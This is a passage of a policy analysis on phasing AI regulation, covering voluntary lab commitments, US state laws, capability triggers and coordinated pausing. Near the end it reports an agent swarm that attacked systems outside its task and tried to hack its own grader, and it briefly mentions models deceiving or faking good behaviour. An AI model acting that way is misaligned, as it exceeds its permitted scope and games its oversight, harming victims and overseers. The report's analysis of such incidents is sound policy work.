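Under either rule, neither government would have to share the bioweapon finding, although the other might urgently want to know. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can fairly easily report an accident caused by its own lab, but it is unlikely to report an attack it ordered.

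The US and China both want to avoid a conflict, so a channel between them can help prevent a misunderstanding even without shared definitions. Suppose an American lab's AI agent accidentally gets into a Chinese power grid. China might take this for an attack by the US government. A US official who calls quickly, explains what happened and says how to block the agent may prevent retaliation.

The call has to be credible, however, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident. Technical details would make the claim more believable, but they might reveal what the model can do. Triolo said whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

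Without a duty to report, silence on an informal channel is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in China is 10% in a given month. If China would report 30% of such incidents, a month of silence lowers the American estimate of that chance only to 7.2% (0.07 ÷ 0.97). If China would report 90%, silence lowers it to 1.1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). So an informal channel is useful for warnings but cannot show that a country is keeping a promise.

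The nuclear hotline gives some reason to start anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963 without listing the incidents that would require its use. In 1971 they signed a separate agreement to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could likewise lead to common methods, which a later agreement would need. However, Kratsios has said the United States will not let dialogue go that far.

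### Wide access as protection

Developers who release their models openly raise a different objection. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. He released his latest model as open source. On this view, an international regulator that restricted capable models would keep them from the many people who would use them for protection, while determined attackers would still find a way to get them.

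The June shutdown of Anthropic's models gives this argument some support. TechCentral reports that it followed a test in which Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. A company's own security team might make the same request. Anthropic showed that less capable rival models could do the same work. The shutdown therefore took a tool away from defenders without stopping attackers from using other models, and nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in this way.

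Whether equal access helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly people can make repairs. Suppose that, without AI, defenders find a software flaw after 200 days and attackers after 300. Users need 30 days to install a fix, so they are safe by day 230. If everyone has a model that finds flaws a hundred times faster, defenders find the flaw on day 2 and attackers on day 3, but users still need 30 days to install the fix. Attackers can then exploit the flaw for 29 days, whereas without AI they had no opportunity.

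A head start for defenders would solve this. If defenders take *d* days to find a flaw and users *p* days to fix it, while attackers take *a* days to find it and get the model *h* days later, users are safe when

$$d + p < a + h$$

In the example, any head start longer than 29 days is enough, though the numbers are invented and real flaws vary widely. For biological threats, *p* might be the time it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the head start would have to be much longer. Tang's argument is therefore strongest for cybersecurity and weakest for biology. Even in cybersecurity, it supports early access for defenders more clearly than immediate open release. A head start requires someone to control the release, though that could be the lab itself.

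Open release is also irreversible, whereas a lab that wrongly holds a model back can publish it later, so it makes sense to test first when the danger is unclear. Testing and openness are compatible. Zhipu itself signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and under Hassabis's plan a developer could publish the weights of any model that passed review. Supporters of open models could accept such a regulator and argue for a high threshold.

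Their most practical reply is that a head start is of little use if another lab publishes an equally capable model a few weeks later. This is a strong objection to national restrictions but a weaker one to international restrictions, whose main purpose is to cover labs in other countries too.

### Incumbents and gatekeepers

Critics of licensing worry about its effect on both the market and political power. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A testing and reporting programme that costs $20 million a year would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $100 million, but only 0.04% if it earns $50 billion. Such rules would have little effect on a leading lab and might protect it from competitors.

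Most proposals exempt small developers, but a company loses the exemption when it becomes large or capable enough to compete with the incumbents, which is when the incumbents gain most from holding it back. Duties that increase gradually, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make this change less abrupt.

Exemptions also don't change who writes the tests. Hassabis would have leading labs help write the early ones, and he wants reviewers to check that a model reasons in text people can read. That may be a sensible safety requirement, but it could exclude a newcomer whose model works differently, even if the newcomer had found another way to make it safe. An independent majority on the board would help if its members had the expertise to challenge the labs.

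The political worry applies regardless of how small developers are treated. Whoever can block a general-purpose model affects every industry that uses it, whereas a drug regulator decides on particular treatments. TechCentral reports that after the June shutdown the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" the government could use against any company it found inconvenient. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, ruled out "an FDA for AI", referring to the US medicines regulator. TechCentral, a South African publication, adds that African governments would have no say in Hassabis's body.

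Yet the shutdown happened without a licensing body. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls designed for physical goods. The US government can therefore already act as a gatekeeper, and a statute that also covered export controls could limit that power.

An international body might further limit misuse of the power to block models. If several governments had to agree before a model was blocked, no single one could use the power against a company it disliked. But a worldwide licensing authority would carry a danger that national regulators do not. When one country bans a useful model by mistake, people elsewhere can keep using it and show that the ban was wrong. If a global authority made the same mistake, the ban would apply everywhere, and there would be no other country to compare with.

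These objections apply most strongly to plans that would let an international body decide who may build or use AI. MIRI's treaty comes closest to that, and Altman's forum would have some of the same power if it could withhold access to American models. The Call for Control proposes an institution that would set standards and help with verification but would not license anyone. It could still favour incumbents through the standards it chose, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

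## Whether voluntary commitments hold and become law

How long stage one should last depends on whether companies keep their voluntary promises and whether legislators later write them into law. If both happen, starting with the leading labs has little downside. If companies drop the promises once they become expensive, or governments treat them as a reason not to legislate, stage one replaces stage two. Companies have made such promises since 2023 and several governments have since passed laws, so there is now some evidence on both questions.

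### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

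*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

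The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This is mildly encouraging for a labs-first scheme, because its members would mostly be the companies that did best.

Companies did well where a promise matched their commercial interest. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which they would presumably do anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none scored above 67%. (The paper gives the average for this promise as both 17% and 22.9%. Those scores allow an average of at most 21%, so 17% is probably right.) Some of the eleven hardly develop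 models themselves and have few weights to protect, but the eleven also include Meta, whose LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A company that earned a point might have done the same without the pledge, so the scores do not measure what the pledge achieved.

In the stronger Seoul commitments of May 2024, the signatories, eventually twenty companies, agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu.ai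 and 01.ai. This is a poor sign for the harder commitments, since publishing a document is among the easiest to keep.

At least one company has kept an expensive voluntary commitment. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations. CSIS notes that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it. Another company with the same model might have made it generally available.

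### What the companies' frameworks promise

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

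Companies score low partly because AI risk management is young, and nobody yet knows how to do much of what the criteria require. But many also lack practices that other companies already follow. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median 20%. Appointing an internal auditor or a risk committee, as banks have done for decades, requires no new science. For analysing and measuring risk, the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that the methods may be missing.

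Much of the wording makes it hard to tell when a promise has been broken. Companies often say they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development. All twelve score below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they will accept. None promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this arrangement self-referential because the labs define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise it when they choose.

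Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Perhaps the leaders could learn from them, but a strict promise is also easier to make if a company's models are unlikely to trigger it.

Companies can also change the documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

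The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Whether the new commitments offset the weakenings depends on what each commitment requires. For example, a new duty to publish a report does not make up for losing a duty to stop.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of material changes, a reader could not. On a looser test, which requires the account only to name the kind of commitment affected, the figure is 30%. Companies failed to identify 70% of their weakenings and 52% of their strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

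These numbers need some caution. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. They agreed much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, so the finding about weakening is more reliable than the one about announcements.

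### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The best-known revision was to the first of these frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability level, the company would have a matching set of safeguards, and would pause development and deployment if they were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause.

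Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but by the time they finish, more powerful models exist. Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Third, one company may be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

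The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state attackers is now one of the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Those reports need outside review only in certain circumstances.

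How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote in the earlier policy. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself. Many outsiders got that impression, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider all lab commitments worthless.

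Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy pushed it to build them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has therefore kept the promises that didn't threaten its place among the leading labs and withdrawn the one that might have, as the competition game would predict. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

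Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was the most honest option. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A law that leaves the same judgement to the developer would create the same kind of incentive, and probably a stronger one.

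When OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some of their work that autumn, each decided for itself when to stop and for how long.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of oversight. The company should monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

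The Accord asks for more than the signatories had put in writing. On internal audit, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia zero, xAI and Google DeepMind 10%, and Anthropic 25%. But the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in an important way, because none of its four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor, which recreates the conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues compared to banks paying for their own credit ratings.

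The two-page Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But according to the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, governments might eventually be right to make the four layers compulsory. Both sides of the argument about stage one can therefore cite the Accord in support of their view.

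On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

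Setting dates improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring progress. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but unless the company publishes the results, they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had enough access or what it found.

### What has become law

Some of this practice is already law in Europe and several US states. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act states the duties of frontier developers broadly, and a code of practice gives the details. Companies can choose to sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, New York in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, and Illinois in 2026 with SB 315. The table draws mainly on CSIS.

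| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure them, report serious incidents; under the code, maintain a safety framework | The AI Office; under the code, outside evaluators too, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
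| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | No compulsory outside evaluator; developers disclose whether they used one | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same test as SB 53 | Publish a framework, report incidents | No compulsory outside evaluator; same disclosure as SB 53 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
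| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Publish a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Compulsory outside evaluators | Evaluators as well as developers can face penalties |

The EU law covers the most models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and that about fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI in practice. Anthropic evidently expects SB 53 to apply to it too, since it has published a separate compliance framework that closely follows the statute's wording.

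The laws also define harm differently. The US state laws mainly cover catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers in Europe must also address risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from 24 hours, under a US state law when someone's life is in immediate danger, to 15 days for less urgent cases.

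SB 53 turns voluntary practice into law. A company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for breaking it, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes' income, whereas the EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' income. Several violations would cost more, and a fine would bring bad publicity, but California's penalty alone would hardly deter a large lab that wanted to release a model early.

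A company that can be fined for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less, though there is no clear sign so far that companies are doing so. Zhu compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and found that weakenings fell slightly, from 78% to 72% of changes to existing commitments. The share that the company failed to identify rose from 60% to 67%. Both differences are weak evidence because Zhu had only eight revisions to compare.

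SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires companies to keep a changelog and to send the AI Office each framework update within five business days. Zhu argues that these duties leave a gap, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. He proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, and Anthropic has already published marked-up versions of five of its seven revisions, though not of version 3.0, the largest.

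Eight Seoul signatories could fail to publish a framework without legal consequence. Even a modest law such as SB 53 removes that option for the developers it covers. The law probably changes more at companies that had no framework than at those that already had one.

### Why modest bills passed

CSIS found that modest state bills passed and strict ones failed, based on six bills that it compared with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers, auditors and the companies that supply computing power, and would have required a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator that left out the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing suppliers.

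Legislators also weakened the bills that passed. They added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. After fierce opposition, the RAISE Act lost the same requirement, its whistleblower protections, and a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. So a company's promise to publish a framework became law fairly easily, but the Seoul promise to withhold an excessively dangerous model did not.

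Illinois is the main exception, because its legislature kept compulsory outside evaluation. This turned a voluntary practice that was still inconsistent across the industry into a legal duty, which is what supporters of phasing hope for. The EU code also requires outside evaluation, but it exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe or who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

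Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. CSIS thinks voluntary practice and law developed together. Many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in each process, and several US bills use the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The EU also passed its Act before most companies had published a framework. If CSIS is right, companies adopted some practices partly because they expected a law, and voluntary practice might develop more slowly once they stop expecting one.

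### What belongs in a statute

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests deciding separately for each safety practice whether to require it through a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or through a rule that names a particular test. A legislature therefore does not have to choose between writing today's practice into law and waiting for something better. Rules give companies more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they are less adaptable, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Most requirements will lie somewhere between the two.

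Their method is to decide, for each practice, the most specific form the requirement should take and who should specify it. A legislature can put the requirement in a statute, give a regulator the power to fill it in, or leave the details to voluntary standards. For the protection of model weights, one of the nine practices to which they apply the method, a statute might, for example, require developers to protect weights against realistic threats. A regulator could decide which attackers count as realistic for a given model, and a technical standard could describe the access controls. When attackers improve, the regulator and the standards body can respond without new legislation.

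Schuett and colleagues recommend that the law initially set mostly high-level principles, with regulators and third parties closely monitoring how developers apply them. They say governments should meanwhile urgently build up their own expertise, and that the requirements should probably become more specific over time. This approach is also phased, but its requirements would be legally binding from the first stage.

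Schuett and colleagues base this recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are new. Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests suggests that both were still true in 2026. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They think regulators know too little to write detailed rules but are better able to judge what a company has done. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with uncertain rules, which is more plausible for a company with $500 million in revenue than for a start-up. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to prefer more detailed rules from the start.

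SB 53 and the RAISE Act follow only part of this advice. They set general requirements and let companies fill in the details, but they do not require anyone outside the company to evaluate its models. Without close oversight, the developer decides what a principle means, much as it does under a voluntary pledge. Illinois and the EU come closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommended.

### A first step or a substitute

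On a hopeful reading, voluntary commitments are slowly becoming law. One company published a framework in 2023, others followed, and within three years governments in Europe and the United States had made such frameworks compulsory. Members of Congress have started to copy the states. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, from Obernolte and Trahan, is built around the same duties as the state laws and also provides for independent verification organisations, a model Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted.

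On the other reading, voluntary schemes are becoming a reason not to have laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The Accord lets the administration say it has dealt with safety, and lets companies say a law would only duplicate what they already do.

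Both readings fit part of the record. Voluntary practices that were easy for companies to follow have become law, mainly publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. Legislators have usually removed more demanding requirements, such as outside evaluation or a duty to hold back a model, and companies have sometimes withdrawn their own commitments to them. Stage one does seem to lead to a stage two, but so far a much weaker one than Amodei or ARI wants. That may be enough for now if the first stage is meant to get governments used to supervising AI companies, but almost nothing in US state law would yet stop a dangerous release.

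The next few months should provide better evidence. A federal law that overrode Illinois's compulsory evaluation and required only disclosure would mean that existing practice had set an upper limit on the law. A law that required the Accord's outside auditors and let a regulator act on their findings would support the hopeful reading. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, so it could show whether the companies met their dates and whether the government now wants to legislate.

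The companies' lobbying will also be informative. A lab that has already hired an independent auditor gives up little by accepting a law that requires one, and gains some assurance that its rivals will have to do the same. If the signatories meet their deadlines and then oppose such a law, the most likely explanation is that they want to remain free to stop the audits.

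## When each stage should begin

The White House Accord works by dates, and governments could also use dates to decide when to start the next stage of regulation. Or they could wait until models reach some level of capability, until an incident shows the danger, or until someone proves that the safety tests work. One of these conditions can be met while another is not. By December 2026, a government waiting for an incident could point to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no one had yet proved that the tests were reliable.

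| Trigger | Who decides | Who uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The legislature, or whoever signs the agreement | The White House Accord; the draft Great American AI Act, whose audit duties would expire after three years | It arrives before the tests are ready, or after the danger |
| A capability threshold | Whoever runs and interprets the tests, often the developer | The labs' safety frameworks; the Call for Control, as a reason to convene states | Tests miss the capability, or the developer explains the result away |
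| An incident | Legislators and officials under public pressure | Sponsors of several bills in Congress | The incident is too mild to change minds, or too severe to recover from |
| Proof that the tests work | A standards body or regulator | Hassabis, for making testing compulsory | Nobody defines proof, so the trial never ends |

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to apply because nobody has to interpret a test result, but it doesn't account for how fast models improve. Waiting for proof that the tests work makes more sense in principle, but it makes the next stage easier to delay. A lab that prefers voluntary testing can always point to another flaw in the tests, and it will usually be right while the science is new. A law could instead make testing compulsory on a set date unless an independent body reports that the tests are not ready.

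### If-then commitments

A capability threshold ties each safeguard to the danger it is meant to control. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises that if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, safeguards Y will be in place. If they are not, it promises to delay deployment or development.

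His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not keep the model.

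Researchers cannot give novices the model and see whether they build a weapon. They can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also let novices exchange messages with a human expert, who plays the part of a future model, to learn which steps are hardest. The cheapest method, and the most common one in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. If it does badly, it would probably be a poor adviser. As Anthropic later found, a good score is only weak evidence that it would be a good one, because the questions are easier than the real task. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards due when tests show that the tripwire is near.

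People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects it next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing.

In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable. Companies would try out voluntary commitments for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible in as little as two years. California and the EU required safety frameworks roughly on that schedule, but by then Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He had also suggested an escape clause for a developer whose careless rival was about to overtake it.

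Developers can also cross a tripwire and carry on. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if a model appeared to deceive people or faked good behaviour. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause now. The argument is informal, and a tripwire from 2020 may have been a bad one, since a model can deceive people without being able to do much harm. But a company can say that about any tripwire once its model has crossed it. The commitment is much stronger if someone outside the company judges the result and the company has specified the safeguards in advance.

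### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment by one lab does nothing about a rival with a similar model. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme for all frontier developers. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
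3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pause would cover training, deployment and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models openly.

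Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme applies only after a failed test, and only to similar models. It also reduces the disadvantage to a lab of reporting a danger, because rivals with similar models have to pause too. Those rivals would have a strong reason to argue that their models are not similar, but Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of similarity to later research. They also leave open what counts as failing. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but a threshold set too high would miss dangerous models.

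A pause by developers could take four forms. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the next, they agree in advance to pause. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models and has a contractual right to warn all of them. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The first three could operate during stage one, and the legal version belongs to stage two.

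In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A company with a competitor close behind would find this harder to agree to than an expert does. According to an analysis in Lawfare, at least one leading company has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Antitrust law remains an obstacle to this kind of coordination, although Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor might reduce it. A coordinated pause, the most useful voluntary kind, may therefore need a statute first, so a government that finishes stage one before it starts legislating might never get such a pause.

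### What followed the Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 shows what an incident can and cannot trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without instructions to do so. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. For those who want incidents to trigger regulation, a warning this clear that did so little harm is about the best they could hope for.

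Members of Congress responded within days, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, but its sponsors had published a related draft in June, so the breach cannot be the main reason for it. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September two representatives, one from each party, cited the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

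The response then slowed. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House had only one more week in session before the midterm elections. By early December Congress had passed no law, although the White House had obtained its voluntary Accord. More than two dozen House members had formed a cross-party caucus, which Lau and colleagues say will look into the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond.

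The breach quickly changed what Congress discussed, but more than four months later it had not changed what labs had to do. One case cannot show how well incidents work as a trigger, and an election campaign was a bad time to test it. An attack that killed people would probably have moved Congress faster. The problem with waiting for an incident is that the law should prevent the kind most likely to get it passed.

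Legislators also tend to write rules for the incident they have just seen. Guidelines on tracking agents, for example, would do nothing about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. An incident can trigger a new stage only if the government hears about it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

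### How far models move while a law is written

Regulators who act early have limited knowledge, but if they wait, they have to change practices that companies and customers already depend on. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and both problems apply to AI. The tests a legislature would need to decide what to require are immature. Meanwhile, the companies have grown so valuable that Trump could dismiss calls for regulation by saying that strong rules would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN reports.

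The speed of AI makes the dilemma worse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months to pass, then by the time it passes the length has grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

METR's long-run estimate is that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, and several estimates from 2026 are close to four months. Over a 24-month legislative process, task length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. If a model can do 16-hour tasks when a bill is introduced, its successors would be able to do tasks that take about one month of full-time work by the time the law passes, or about six months at the faster rate.

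METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. Legislators cannot easily tell which trend they face, and a legal threshold of 100 hours, for example, would be very hard to apply until someone builds longer tests. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, because a model could be capable of months of accounting work and still be no help to a terrorist.

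The same formula gives the size of the buffer that an if-then commitment needs. If a safeguard takes six months to build and capability doubles every four months, a lab has to start when its model is at about 35% of the dangerous level. A legislature that needs 24 months would have to start at 1/64 of that level, or less than 2%. Few people would vote for a law at that point, because there would be almost no visible sign of the danger.

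One solution is to pass the law early, leave the tests to a regulator, as ARI proposes, and have its duties begin when a model crosses a threshold. Companies may also accept such a law more easily while its strictest duties do not yet apply to anyone.

International agreements have usually taken longer than two years:

| Arrangement | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 | Its statute took effect in July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
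| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland raised the idea at the UN in 1958 | Countries signed it from 1968, and it took effect in 1970 | About 12 years |
| UN cyber norms | The first UN expert group met in 2004 | A later group agreed 11 voluntary norms in 2015 | About 11 years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |

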